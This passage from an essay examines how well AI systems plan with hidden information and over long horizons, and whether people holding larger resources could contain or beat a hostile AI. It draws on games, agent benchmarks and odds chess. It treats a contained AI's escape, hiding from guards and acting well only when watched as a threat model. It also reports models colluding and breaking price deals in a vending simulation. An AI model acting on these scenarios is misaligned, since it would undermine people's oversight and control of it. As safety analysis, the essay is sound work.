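When this condition holds, an agent that starts with the wrong belief soon corrects it. Golowich and colleagues proved that the expected error after t steps is at most (1 − γ⁴)ᵗ times the number of states. For a sensor that reports the true state half the time and a random state otherwise, γ is one half, and this bound halves about every 11 steps. The agent can therefore plan nearly as well as possible using only its recent observations. The number of steps it must remember grows only with the logarithm of the size of the problem.

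The resulting planning time is quasipolynomial, roughly n raised to the power of log n for a problem of size n. With n = 1,000, that is about 10³⁰ steps, compared with about 10³⁰¹ for a method that takes 2ⁿ steps. Neither is practical, but the difference shows how much of the difficulty came from the lack of useful observations.

Dobson and colleagues got a similar result from a weaker condition. They assume that a guess of the state from a single observation is right with probability at least ρ, whatever the state is. If ρ is 0.1, at least one of the last 46 guesses is right with about 99% probability. If the agent knew when the last correct guess was, it could work out its belief from what has happened since. It doesn't know this, so it keeps track of how long ago that guess probably was. A computer can check this condition quickly, whereas finding the best γ for a given sensor can be very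 hard.

Golowich and colleagues also argued that nobody could do much better than quasipolynomial time, even with informative observations. Their proof assumes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that solving 3-SAT, a standard logic puzzle, takes time exponential in its number of variables. OpenAI refuted that hypothesis in October 2026 with a machine-checked proof. Results that relied on it may still be true, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow points out in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity. But they have lost their proofs, and nobody now knows whether much faster planning is possible in worlds with informative observations. Dobson and colleagues, writing in November, still present the limit as conditional on the hypothesis.

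The refutation of the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) is unlikely to help any planner soon. Szeider's *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* calculates that OpenAI's algorithm tries every possibility unless the puzzle has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, which is more than any computer could store. The results on PSPACE and undecidability do not depend on the hypothesis.

### The same limits apply to people

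These theorems describe the planning problem itself, so they apply to anyone who tries to solve it. They don't show that no AI could plan well when information is hidden. A guard who wants to know whether an AI system is trustworthy also faces a hidden state, because the guard cannot see the system's goals. Each well-behaved answer gives the guard uncertain evidence about those goals, and much less of it if the system behaves well only while somebody is watching.

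People cope with hidden information every day, mostly by intuition, which is a way of approximating. Machines can approximate too. Neither side can find the perfect plan, so the outcome depends on who approximates better and who gets better observations.

Guards can change only the second factor. Golowich and colleagues remark that people often can't change how a system behaves over time but can add sensors to observe it better. Guards can log everything a boxed system writes while showing it very little. The furniture maker has no such advantage over the sawmill, since each knows its own limits and has to guess the other's. Hidden information handicaps a superior planner mainly when its opponents know more than it does.

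### What an opponent adds

The tiger stays where it is no matter how often the agent listens. A human opponent would notice the listening and might make a noise behind the wrong door to mislead the agent. Against such an opponent, as in the sawmill negotiation, the best move depends on what a player would have done with different information. This is easiest to see in a simple form of poker.

Suppose the pot holds 100 chips. Ana's hand is equally likely to be a sure winner or a sure loser, and only she knows which. She can bet another 100 chips or show her cards. If she bets, Ben can fold, which gives her the pot, or match the bet and see her hand.

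If Ana bets only with the good hand, Ben will learn to fold whenever she bets. She wins 100 chips with the good hand and nothing with the bad one, an average of 50. If she bets with every hand, Ben will always match her bet. She wins 200 with the good hand and loses 100 with the bad one, which also averages 50. She does best by betting with every good hand and half of the bad ones. A third of her bets are then bluffs, and Ben gains nothing on average whether he folds or matches. If he matches half the time, she averages 150 with the good hand and nothing with the bad one, or 75 overall.

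The bluffs themselves earn nothing on average, but Ana gains from them because they make Ben call more often when she has the good hand. A program that looked only at the cards Ana holds could not work out what her bet is worth, because that also depends on how she would play other hands.

Ben can also protect himself by calling at random half the time. Ana then cannot average more than 75 chips, however clever she is and even if she knows his policy. Guards could do something similar by checking a random sample of a system's actions, as long as it can't predict which ones. In a game this small, anyone can learn a policy that a superintelligence could not beat by more than a known amount. People would be fairly safe if they could also do this in large games, but the calculation is far too hard for them. Machines cannot do it exactly either, but they have become much better at it than people.

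### From poker to fog-of-war chess

Poker was the first of these games in which programs beat top professionals. Libratus, described in 2018, beat them one-on-one at Texas hold'em, and Pluribus, described in 2019, beat several at once. But a player in this game can hold only 1,326 different hands. With two players there are about 1.6 million combinations, few enough for a computer to keep in memory. Earlier methods relied on this, and the computing resources they needed grew with the amount of hidden information.

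In fog-of-war chess, players see only their own pieces and the squares those pieces can move to. There is no check, and a player wins by capturing the enemy king. In *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games*, Zhang and Sandholm (2026) estimate that a player often has to consider a million possible positions, and sometimes a billion. The number can rise from hundreds to millions and fall back within a few moves.

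Reasoning about what the opponent thinks is harder still. A player has to consider positions the opponent might think possible, then positions the opponent might think the player thinks possible, and so on. Zhang and Sandholm show two positions that look unrelated but are connected by nine levels of this reasoning. Including every level can bring in 10¹⁸ positions, so the methods that worked for poker would not work here.

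Their program, Obscuro, keeps a list of every position consistent with what it has seen. On each turn it does the following:

1. It picks a few hundred positions from the list at random and adds them to the calculations it saved from its last move.
2. It drops any position that it knows the opponent knows it has ruled out.
3. It looks for policies for both players that neither could improve on alone, like the mix of bets and calls in the poker example.
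4. It explores the most relevant lines of play further and repeats the calculation until its time runs out.
5. It chooses a move, sometimes at random from up to three good ones.

The second step could in theory discard something important, but it makes the problem small enough to solve. It also lets Obscuro bluff, because the program can reason about what its opponent doesn't know. Earlier programs for another hidden-information form of chess sometimes assumed that the opponent could see everything, which made bluffing pointless.

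Obscuro played 20 games against the top-ranked player on chess.com and won 16 to 4. The match took two days, so the human could study the first ten games overnight. Obscuro also won 97 of 100 completed games against weaker but experienced players, and scored 85.1% over 1,000 games against the best earlier program. It ran on ordinary consumer hardware.

Zhang and Sandholm also tested a version of Obscuro that judged positions by a crude count of pieces and visible squares instead of using Stockfish. It was much weaker than the full program but still scored 55% against the earlier one, so Obscuro's way of reasoning about hidden positions was valuable even without expert knowledge of chess. More time per move also helped, but the gains shrank as the time increased. A version with an eighth of a second scored 56.4% against one with a sixteenth, while a version with 16 seconds scored only 52.3%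 against one with 8. Ordinary chess programs show the same pattern, so the shrinking gains don't suggest that hidden information makes extra planning useless.

### Stratego and Generals.io

Obscuro has to list every possible position, which is impractical in Stratego because there are 10³³ or more hidden arrangements. An earlier industrial effort spent millions of dollars on computing for Stratego without surpassing the best humans. Sokota and colleagues' program, Ataraxos, did surpass them, and it cost a few thousand dollars to train.

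Ataraxos learned by playing 163 million games against itself. In this kind of training, each change in a player's policy changes what its opponent should do, so the two can cycle through strategies without improving. To prevent this, Sokota and colleagues let the program make large changes early in training while pushing it to keep its play varied, then gradually reduced both the size of the changes and the pressure for variety. They then trained a second neural network, called a belief network, to predict an opponent's hidden pieces from what a player can see. It can produce likely arrangements one at a time, without calculating the probability of all 10³³.

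Before each move, Ataraxos uses the belief network to generate possible arrangements of the hidden pieces and plays out its options on them. In the match it won against Pim Niemeijer, the game's most decorated player, it played out 1,000 continuations per move, looking up to 40 moves ahead (counting both players' moves), and took 1.26 seconds on average.

Niemeijer had a fair chance to find a weakness. The games took three weeks, and he earned a bonus for each win or draw. He knew that the program would not adapt to him, so he could test its habits in one game and exploit them in the next. The program's belief network had learned only from its own games, which created some risk that a human might arrange the pieces in ways the program would never choose. Sokota and colleagues designed the training to make the network cope better with unfamiliar opponents. At the 2025 world championship, Ataraxos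 played 40 more games against attendees and won 38.

The same methods also worked in other games. Ataraxos won all four of its 50-game series against champions of Barrage Stratego, a shorter, riskier version of Stratego with fewer pieces. Other versions of Ataraxos beat the best existing programs at Hanabi, in which players cooperate but can't see their own cards, and at dou dizhu, a Chinese card game in which two players team up against a third.

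In Generals.io, two armies spread across a grid of up to 23 by 23 squares, moving at the same time every half-second, and each tries to capture the other's base. Each player sees only its own territory and the squares next to it, plus a scoreboard of both sides' land and troop totals. Feints work well, since an army can march unseen and attack an undefended base from behind.

*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes an agent for this game that was trained in seven days on four graphics processors. It learned only by playing against itself and was rewarded only for winning or losing. An untrained agent almost never captured the enemy base on a full-sized map, so the researchers first put the bases two to six squares apart and increased the distance as the agent improved. In two months on the game's public ladder, the agent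 ranked first in all ten weekly standings and won 946 of its 1,147 rated games.

Nobody programmed the agent to keep a belief state, but it seems to have learned something similar. Straka and colleagues examined the parts of its network that pick out areas of the map, and found one that tracked the probable location of the enemy base. After the armies had met but before the base was visible, this part focused on the correct area or one next to it on 79% of turns, compared with 12% for random guessing. The researchers did not show that the agent uses this information to choose its moves, but it would be surprising if something so useful played no role.

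| Program and game | Human opponent | Wins | Losses | Draws | Score, counting draws as half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obscuro, fog-of-war chess | Top-ranked player | 16 | 4 | 0 | 80% |
| Ataraxos, Stratego | Most decorated player | 15 | 1 | 4 | 85% |
| Generals.io agent | Mithraaaa | 189 | 67 | 0 | 74% |
| Generals.io agent | shimatetsu | 32 | 18 | 0 | 64% |

The results of Mithraaaa and shimatetsu, the two highest-rated humans on the Generals.io ladder, show that hidden information still leaves good players some chance of winning individual games. Sokota and colleagues explain that strong play in Stratego requires a lot of randomness, so a competent player beats a top player more often than in chess.

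The value of those chances depends on how often people need to win. Mithraaaa won about 26% of games. If each game were independent, a player with that record would have about a 95% chance of winning at least one of ten games, but less than two chances in a million of winning all ten. A system's uncertainty could therefore help guards a great deal if they only have to catch it once, but they could not rely on that uncertainty if they have to stop every attempt.

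### Testing unequal information

In these games, hidden information no longer protects people from a better planner. The same is probably true wherever somebody can build a fast, accurate simulator. All three programs depended on such a simulator. Straka and colleagues' simulator runs more than 40 million turns per second and reproduced 10,000 real games without an error. With that much practice, a program can learn what its observations imply and how often to bluff.

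These matches also gave both sides the same view of the game, or equally limited views. Guards hope to see far more than the system they are guarding, and nobody has measured in these games how much that would help. Researchers could measure this by having Obscuro play under the usual fog while they showed its human opponents more and more of the board, until the two sides won equally often. If people still lost with a full view, secrecy alone would be a weak defence against a superior planner. If they started winning after seeing only a few extra squares, watching a contained system and limiting what it can learn about its guards would deserve much more effort.

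## Whether AI planning carries over to environments without a simulator

Ataraxos played 163 million games of Stratego against itself before it played a human champion. Completing that many three-week negotiations one after another would take more than nine million years. Most of what an escaped AI system would have to do to gain power, such as earning money and winning allies, is more like negotiating than playing Stratego, so we need to know how well AI systems plan when they can't practise first.

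### What a simulator provides

A simulator saves time and also lets a program compare two moves from the same position. If the furniture maker's agent makes a low offer and the mill walks away, the agent never learns what a higher offer would have achieved. Trying a higher offer on the next mill would not settle the question, because that mill will have different debts and a different owner. Results can also take longer to appear than they do in a game, since a bad three-year contract may look fine until the third year. Some trials cannot be repeated. For example, a contained system that sets off an alarm while trying to get out may not get another chance.

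AI systems have partial substitutes for this practice. Language models learn from a large written record of how people have negotiated, traded and fought. A developer whose agents work for thousands of customers can also observe thousands of negotiations at once. This provides plenty of evidence about quick outcomes, such as whether an email gets a reply, but it doesn't shorten the wait for slow ones, such as how a three-year contract turns out.

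ARC-AGI-3, a set of small interactive games from the ARC Prize Foundation, measures how well a system copes without practice. The player sees a grid of coloured cells, has a few possible actions, and must work out the rules and the goal without instructions. The score depends on how many actions the player uses compared with people, so an agent that succeeds through long trial and error scores poorly. When the foundation released the full set in March 2026, people could solve every game, while the leading AI models scored below 1%. Models have improved a great deal since, so this result mainly shows that an AI system could be excellent at programming and still need far more trials than a person to understand something new.

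### Learned simulators

If nobody can write a simulator, a system can try to learn one. Researchers call the result a world model. It is a neural network that predicts what will happen next, given the current situation and a possible action. To train it, developers record long sequences of observations and actions, have the network predict each observation from what came before, and adjust the network when its prediction is wrong. An agent can then practise inside the world model without acting in the real environment.

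DeepMind's MuZero, described in 2019, learned to play chess and Go about as well as AlphaZero while planning with a model it had learned itself. But it learned that model from millions of games in which an ordinary program applied the rules. Dreamer 4, a 2025 system, is closer to what an agent in the open world would need. It learned a model of the video game Minecraft from about 2,500 hours of recorded human play and practised only inside that model. It then found diamonds in the real game in a small fraction of attempts, a task that can take more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions. Google DeepMind's Genie 3, announced in August 2025, could turn a written description into a world that people can explore and keep that world consistent for a few minutes.

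Longer simulations are difficult because the model bases each prediction on its previous ones, so one early mistake can spoil everything after it. A planner also tends to pick the plans that its model overestimates most. Suppose an agent compares 1,000 plans that are all worth nothing, and its model misjudges each by a random amount with a standard deviation of 10 points. The plan that looks best will seem to be worth about 32 points. With a million plans, that figure rises to nearly 49. When plans differ in real value, extra search still helps, but the chosen plan will fall short of its predicted value more often than the agent expects. Chess programs avoid this problem because their simulator is exact.

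The usual remedy is to predict only a few steps ahead, act, observe the result and plan again. A machine could keep a pinball under control indefinitely this way, but the method works only if the agent gets frequent observations. The furniture maker's agent could rehearse by having a language model play the mill's owner. Hearing many plausible replies might well improve the agent's tone and opening offer, but it would not learn how much this particular mill owes the bank.

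### How mistakes add up and how repairs help

The usual arithmetic, in which a 1% risk per step leaves only about 37% of plans intact after 100 steps, assumes that the agent never repairs a mistake. Suppose instead that it makes a mistake with probability p at each step, and notices and repairs a share c of its mistakes before they do lasting damage. Its chance of completing n steps is then

(1 − p(1 − c))ⁿ

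With p at 1%, repairs change the result dramatically:

| Share of mistakes repaired | Success over 100 steps | Success over 1,000 steps | Length at which half of plans succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 0.004% | 69 steps |
| 90% | 90% | 37% | 690 steps |
| 99% | 99% | 90% | 6,900 steps |

Small improvements in reliability can greatly lengthen the tasks an AI system can finish. An agent that goes from repairing 90% of its mistakes to 99% can carry out plans ten times as long, though someone watching only a few steps would hardly notice the difference.

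However, some mistakes are permanent. If one in 20 is, c cannot rise above 95%, and half of all plans fail within about 1,400 steps unless the agent makes fewer mistakes. In programming, almost no mistakes are permanent, because the agent can run the tests and restore an earlier version of the code. A system hiding from its guards is much worse off, because it cannot make them forget what they have seen.

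### How long a task AI agents can finish

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has the best-known measurements of long tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. Researchers pay skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and record how long they take. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which we can write as

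P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the time a person needs, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the length at which the agent succeeds half the time. METR calls h the agent's 50% time horizon. It measures how much human work a task contains, not how far into the future the agent has to plan. Agents usually finish the tasks several times faster than people do.

AI models' measured time horizons have risen very quickly. At the start of 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest, at about five hours. In January, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, predicted that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By March that prediction already looked much too conservative, as Cotra admitted in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), because Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours. In November METR published new measurements using much longer tasks in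 *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months, which is about tenfold growth in a year.

The exact horizon lengths are uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In January, METR (2026) had measured human times for only five of its 31 tasks longer than eight hours and had estimated the rest. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler calculated that a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the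 analysis.

A tenfold increase in the time a task takes humans may not always make it harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty hardly increases between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

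METR's results also suggest that the accumulation of random slips explains only some of agents' failures. If it explained all of them, tasks of the same length would have about the same success rate. On tasks close to GPT-5's time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, the model always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. It probably lacked some skill or knowledge needed for the tasks it always failed, so checking its work more carefully might not have helped.

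These measurements make it hard to argue that AI systems cannot carry out thousands of steps in sequence. But the tasks are self-contained and have clear goals, and a program can check the results within minutes. They are short-term tasks in Barak and Edelman's sense, even if they would take a person many hours, so they do not show whether skill stops mattering at long horizons.

### Work that a program can't check

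AI systems do worse when the work is less tidy. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September report on how the company's own researchers use AI agents, found that over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. People were supplying some of the repairs described above. High-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote. In a second report in November, OpenAI measured how often agents succeed alone. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that runs finished models.

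*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares such company data with estimates based on METR's tasks. For the same models, the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time was 33 times as long in the METR-based estimates as in OpenAI's data, and 41 times as long as in Google's. Naam's figures imply that this length was about 12 minutes in real use at OpenAI and 9 at Google. The comparison combines two different kinds of measurement, and it may be somewhat unfair to the agents because, as Naam discusses, employees sometimes ask for things that nobody could do. But a few impossible requests are unlikely to explain all of a gap this large.

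Other tests have found the same weakness. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on actual tasks from the research institute Epoch AI, and none met the standard the institute expects of its employees. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its researchers found none of the designs useful, though they rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026).

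Models are also improving at judgment, but from a lower level. One likely reason is that developers can train them by reinforcement learning wherever a program can check the answer. Coding tests provide such a check, much as a simulator does, but nobody has an equally fast way to check whether a research direction was a good idea.

### Running a shop for a year

A shop has customers, suppliers and delays, so running one is closer to business strategy than a coding task is. The AI safety testing company Andon Labs built a simulated vending-machine business in which an agent orders stock, sets prices and pays a daily fee. In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) found that every model they tested had some runs that went badly wrong. An agent might forget an order or misread a delivery date, and then fall into a loop of irrelevant activity from which it rarely recovered. The failures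 did not start when the model's memory filled up. Each step was easy, and the agents' main weakness was in noticing that something had gone wrong and getting back to work.

Later models cope much better. In Vending-Bench 2, as Epoch AI describes it, the agent runs the vending business for a simulated year and must deal with dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and refund requests. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy would make about $63,000. In a competitive version in August 2026, three models ran rival machines on the same street and could email each other. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. GPT-5.6 Sol had proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. The $11,182 isn't directly comparable with the $63,000 because the three machines shared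 customers.

*MerchantBench* compares language models directly with people at running an online shop for a simulated year, using records of 98,843 real products. The agent hears about supplier problems promptly but learns only later how its customers' orders turned out, so it has to revisit earlier decisions. Eight models, each tested with two sets of supporting software, completed 48 runs. The best combination of model and software ended with 27.3% of the human participants' average net assets.

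This is a poor result for AI, but it also counts against the idea that skill brings little advantage over a year. The people did nearly four times as well as the best AI, whereas people and models would have finished with similar amounts if luck mattered far more than skill. Supporters of Barak and Edelman's view can reply that a simulated year is a long series of short decisions. A shopkeeper who prices something badly finds out within weeks and can change the price, so someone with no foresight beyond a month could still do well. The same is true of many real businesses, and perhaps of many ways for an escaped AI to get money.

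Developers could train agents in simulated shops, so real shops are a better test of whether the skill carries over. In the first phase of Anthropic's Project Vend, in spring 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's office for about a month and lost money. It sold metal cubes for less than they cost, and when employees persuaded it to stop giving discounts, it started again within days. In December 2025, Anthropic reported that newer models, with better tools for tracking stock and costs, mostly made a profit. They still nearly agreed to a contract for future deliveries of onions before an employee pointed out that US law bans trading in onion futures.

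Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes seven real vending machines whose agents chose the stock, prices and suppliers. People restocked the machines and did other physical tasks for a fee. The company has since moved on to cafes, stores and radio stations. Petersson (2026), in a talk also called *Vending-Bench*, explains how the operating histories of these businesses can become repeatable tests. Such tests can start from real problems, but somebody still has to guess what would have happened if the agent had acted differently.

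The customers in these experiments were mostly friendly, and the experimenters wanted the agents to do well. A hostile system would have to build its business while others tried to find it and shut it down, which no shop experiment has tested.

### Forecasts at different distances

Forecasting isolates one part of long-term planning, because the forecaster does not have to act. It should also directly test Barak and Edelman's claim. If they are right, skilled forecasters should clearly beat simple rules on questions about next month but have almost no lead on questions about the next decade.

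ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI models with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting events. It uses a version of the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). Lower scores are better, and someone who always said 50% would score 0.25. In October 2025, the institute reported scores of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5. It projected that models would match superforecasters around November 2026 if they kept improving at the same rate.

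Those scores are more than a year old, so we can't use them to judge who is ahead today. They also don't settle Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI will not forecast meaningfully better than trained people. To test it, researchers would have to see whether AI systems keep improving after matching the human score or level off near it.

Some ForecastBench questions ask about events up to ten years away, but the first round was in July 2024, so the earliest three-year questions will not resolve until the summer of 2027 and the earliest ten-year questions until 2034. So far, ForecastBench can compare forecasters only on predictions up to about two years ahead, and most of the evidence comes from much shorter ones.

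### Strategy over years

Hardly anyone has tested AI systems on strategy that takes years to show results. General-purpose agents that can run a business at all are too recent, and no model stays at the frontier long enough for anyone to see how its three-year plan turns out. Existing results don't show whether AI systems are improving at long-term strategy as fast as at programming, or whether the skill depends on feedback that arrives too slowly for them to learn it.

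A large retail chain could find out which by randomly assigning similar shops to a leading AI model, a much weaker model or experienced human managers. If profits typically varied by 30% from shop to shop, it would need about 140 shops in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% difference. The chain would compare profits after a month, a year and three years. In half of each group's shops, the manager could change plans every week, while in the rest the manager would have to commit to one plan for the whole period.

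If skill helps little over long horizons, the leading model's advantage over the weaker one should shrink as the plans they must commit to get longer. If the advantage lasted only in the shops where the model could change plans every week, it would come from correcting mistakes quickly, and guards could remove much of it by limiting how often a system receives information from the outside world. If the model stayed well ahead even with a three-year plan it could not change, Barak and Edelman's main reason for thinking that people could compete with a hostile AI would be wrong.

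## How large an advantage lets a weaker side win

Even if the leading AI systems turn out to plan better than people over several years, people might still enter a conflict with one of them holding nearly all the computers, money and weapons themselves. A large enough head start can make up for worse planning. Nobody can run that conflict as an experiment to find out how large an advantage people would need, but chess players have long played a small version of it by giving odds, where the stronger player starts with a handicap.

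Odds chess is a useful model because both skill and resources can be measured. Elo ratings measure skill, and piece values measure resources. By the usual count, a pawn is worth 1 point, a knight or bishop 3, a rook 5 and a queen 9, so each player normally starts with 39 points of material besides the king. A player who gives queen odds starts with 30.

### Elo ratings

A win scores 1 point and a draw scores half. If a player rated R_A meets one rated R_B, the Elo system predicts that the first will score on average

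E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

Two equal players each have an expected score of 0.5. A player rated 200 points higher than the opponent has an expected score of 0.76, and one rated 400 points higher has 0.91. On the scale of FIDE, the international chess federation, a solid club player might be rated 1800, an international master about 2400 and the best player in the world a little over 2800.

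The formula also works in reverse. If a player takes a share s of the points against opponents with an average rating of R, the results are those of someone rated

R + 400 · log₁₀(s / (1 − s))

This is called a performance rating.

### An amateur against Stockfish

*When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, a 2023 blog post by titotal, describes a series of games titotal played against Stockfish 14 at different odds. titotal's estimated rating was about 1100, and Stockfish's was about 3549. Without odds, the Elo formula gives titotal an expected score of about one point in 1.3 million games.

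| Missing from Stockfish's side | titotal's extra material | titotal's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Rook | 14% | About 2% |
| Two bishops | 18% | About 50% |
| Queen | 30% | About 90% |

titotal played ten games at queen odds, and about 50 at rook odds before winning one. These samples are small, but the jump from 2% at rook odds to 90% at queen odds is far too large to be luck.

titotal won by avoiding gross blunders and trading pieces at every opportunity. At queen odds, the material starts at 39 points against 30. Once all the bishops and knights have gone, it is 27 against 18, so the same queen is now a 50% advantage, and Stockfish has fewer pieces with which to set traps. This worked badly at rook odds because a rook usually sits in the corner until late in the game. Until then, titotal was in effect playing Stockfish on level terms, and had often lost the advantage before the extra rook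 could do anything.

An advantage is also worth more to a more skilled player. The grandmaster Larry Kaufman, quoted by titotal, estimated that an extra knight is worth about 1,000 rating points to an international master, 600 to a player rated 1800 and perhaps 50 to an average eight-year-old.

titotal concluded that cleverness does not guarantee victory, since an amateur who would never beat Stockfish on level terms can beat it with an extra queen. This limits the argument that we can predict Stockfish's victory without predicting its moves. However, other chess players objected that Stockfish was a poor choice of opponent. It chooses moves on the assumption that its opponent will reply perfectly, so it rarely gambles on a trap that a perfect player would see through. A human grandmaster who gave an amateur a queen would set traps constantly.

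### Engines trained to play from behind

*Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)*, a post on the chess site Lichess, uses rock-paper-scissors to explain the difference. A player who chooses at random cannot lose on average, but gains nothing from an opponent who plays rock too often. A player who notices the habit and plays paper more often will win more, but risks losing to an opponent who notices and switches to scissors. Stockfish plays more like the first player, but a side that starts without a queen needs to play like the second, because it can win only if its opponent makes mistakes.

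Leela Chess Zero is a free chess engine modelled on AlphaZero. *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) describes how Leela's developers trained a version on games at knight odds, where Leela starts without one of its knights, against another engine that imitated strong human players. The new version then played 18 games at the same odds against grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman, with 15 minutes each plus 10 seconds per move. It won 14, drew 2 and lost 2. The best previous results at this handicap and speed came from the engine Komodo Dragon, which had won 3, drawn 8 and lost 10 over three matches with grandmasters.

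The developers also had to change how the engine searches. An ordinary engine explores thousands of continuations, and on the opponent's turns it concentrates more and more on the reply that looks strongest. Suppose a trap gains 5 points of material if the opponent misses the right reply and loses 1 point otherwise. After a short search, the engine might give the right reply a weight of 30%, so the trap appears to be worth 0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 1 = 3.2 points. A longer search shifts nearly all the weight to the right reply, so the trap appears to lose about 1 point. The engine then rejects it, although a human might well have fallen for it.

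Joshi (2025), in *Search-contempt*, fixed this by freezing the weights on the opponent's replies after a set amount of search, while the engine goes on improving its own moves. The engine then has a more realistic picture of a fallible opponent. Joshi tested both methods at queen odds against the same opponent:

| Positions searched per move | Wins with ordinary search | Wins with frozen replies |
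|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

Extra computation eventually made the engine worse at odds chess when the engine used ordinary search, but kept helping when it had a better model of its opponent. The new method gained the odds engines about 150 rating points against people online.

These engines now beat some of the best players in the world. In *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, Kaufman reports that grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura lost blitz matches (a few minutes per player) 14–2 when he started with an extra knight and 9.5–4.5 when he started with an extra rook. Nakamura had expected the rook to make more of a difference.

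titotal's result at queen odds looks very different in this light. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem*, a person now needs to be almost as good as an international master to break even with the engine in blitz at queen odds. If that means a rating of 2300, someone rated 1100 would expect about one point in 1,000 games. More time would help, and the formula is crude for such large gaps, but it is hard to believe that titotal would still win 90%. A queen seemed a safe advantage only because nobody had yet built an engine to overcome it. Tests against existing systems may therefore underestimate how much of a head start people will need against later ones.

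### The Jerusalem match

Most games against the odds engines are casual and online. On 29 November 2025, 19 players faced the engines under stricter conditions at a chess club in Jerusalem, with prize money and supervision to prevent cheating. Each player had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds per move, while the engines moved at blitz speed. Kaufman ran the engines on two home computers, one of which played up to 12 games at once.

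Of the 38 games, 31 were at rook odds. The engine won 18 of these, drew 8 and lost 5, which gives it 18 + 8/2 = 22 points. The players had an average rating of 2166, so its performance rating was

2166 + 400 · log₁₀(22/9) ≈ 2166 + 155 = 2321

This rating is high enough for FIDE's master title, which requires 2300, and the engine earned it while starting every game without a rook. Because it comes from only 31 games, the figure could easily be 100 points too high or too low. Many of the players were also teenagers who may have been underrated. Kaufman estimates that a player would need a rating of about 2400 for an even match at rook odds and 2600 at knight odds.

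The engine won mostly by creating complicated positions in which the human eventually overlooked something, though Kaufman found few obvious blunders. The five human winners simplified into endgames where the extra material decided the game. A master with an extra rook had very little room for error. All five winners had an accuracy of at least 97%, measured by comparing each move with Stockfish's analysis, and some players lost with 90% to 92%. Part of this pattern is built into the measure, because accuracy falls whenever a player's winning chances fall, and a player who starts a rook ahead and wins has usually lost little of that advantage.

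### Time to think

The same engine has played blitz at rook odds against grandmasters from the world's top 50, mostly with 3 minutes each plus 2 seconds per move. They had an average rating of 2714 and took 25% of the points. In the slower Jerusalem games, people rated nearly 550 points lower took 29%. Comparing the engine's performance in the two settings, Kaufman estimates that the extra time was worth about 600 rating points. He puts the usual difference between blitz and slow chess at about 500 points, so people seem to benefit even more from extra time when they have an advantage to protect.

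Even one extra second per move can help the weaker side. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a contest in which the engine started each game without its queen and its opponent started without a knight. The first titled player to come out ahead over 30 consecutive games would win $300. With 3 minutes and no added time, the engine scored over 86% against strong players. Kaufman then added one second per move, which gave players about 40% more time in the games they won, since those typically took more than 70 moves. The engine's performance rating fell by more than 100 points, though some of the drop probably came from players getting used to its style. Only Jeffery Xiong, one of the world's best blitz players, won the prize, by 20 games to 14.

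Results from casual games probably make the engines look stronger than they are. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, an analysis of games on Lichess, suggests two reasons. People who start winning consistently tend to stop or choose a harder handicap, while people who keep losing stay interested. The engine also moves quickly, and opponents match its pace even though they don't have to. In the discussion, one player adds that people may resign early because the games are unrated and the engine always accepts a rematch. Together, these effects may inflate the engine's ratings by a couple of hundred points, though the Jerusalem match avoided most of them.

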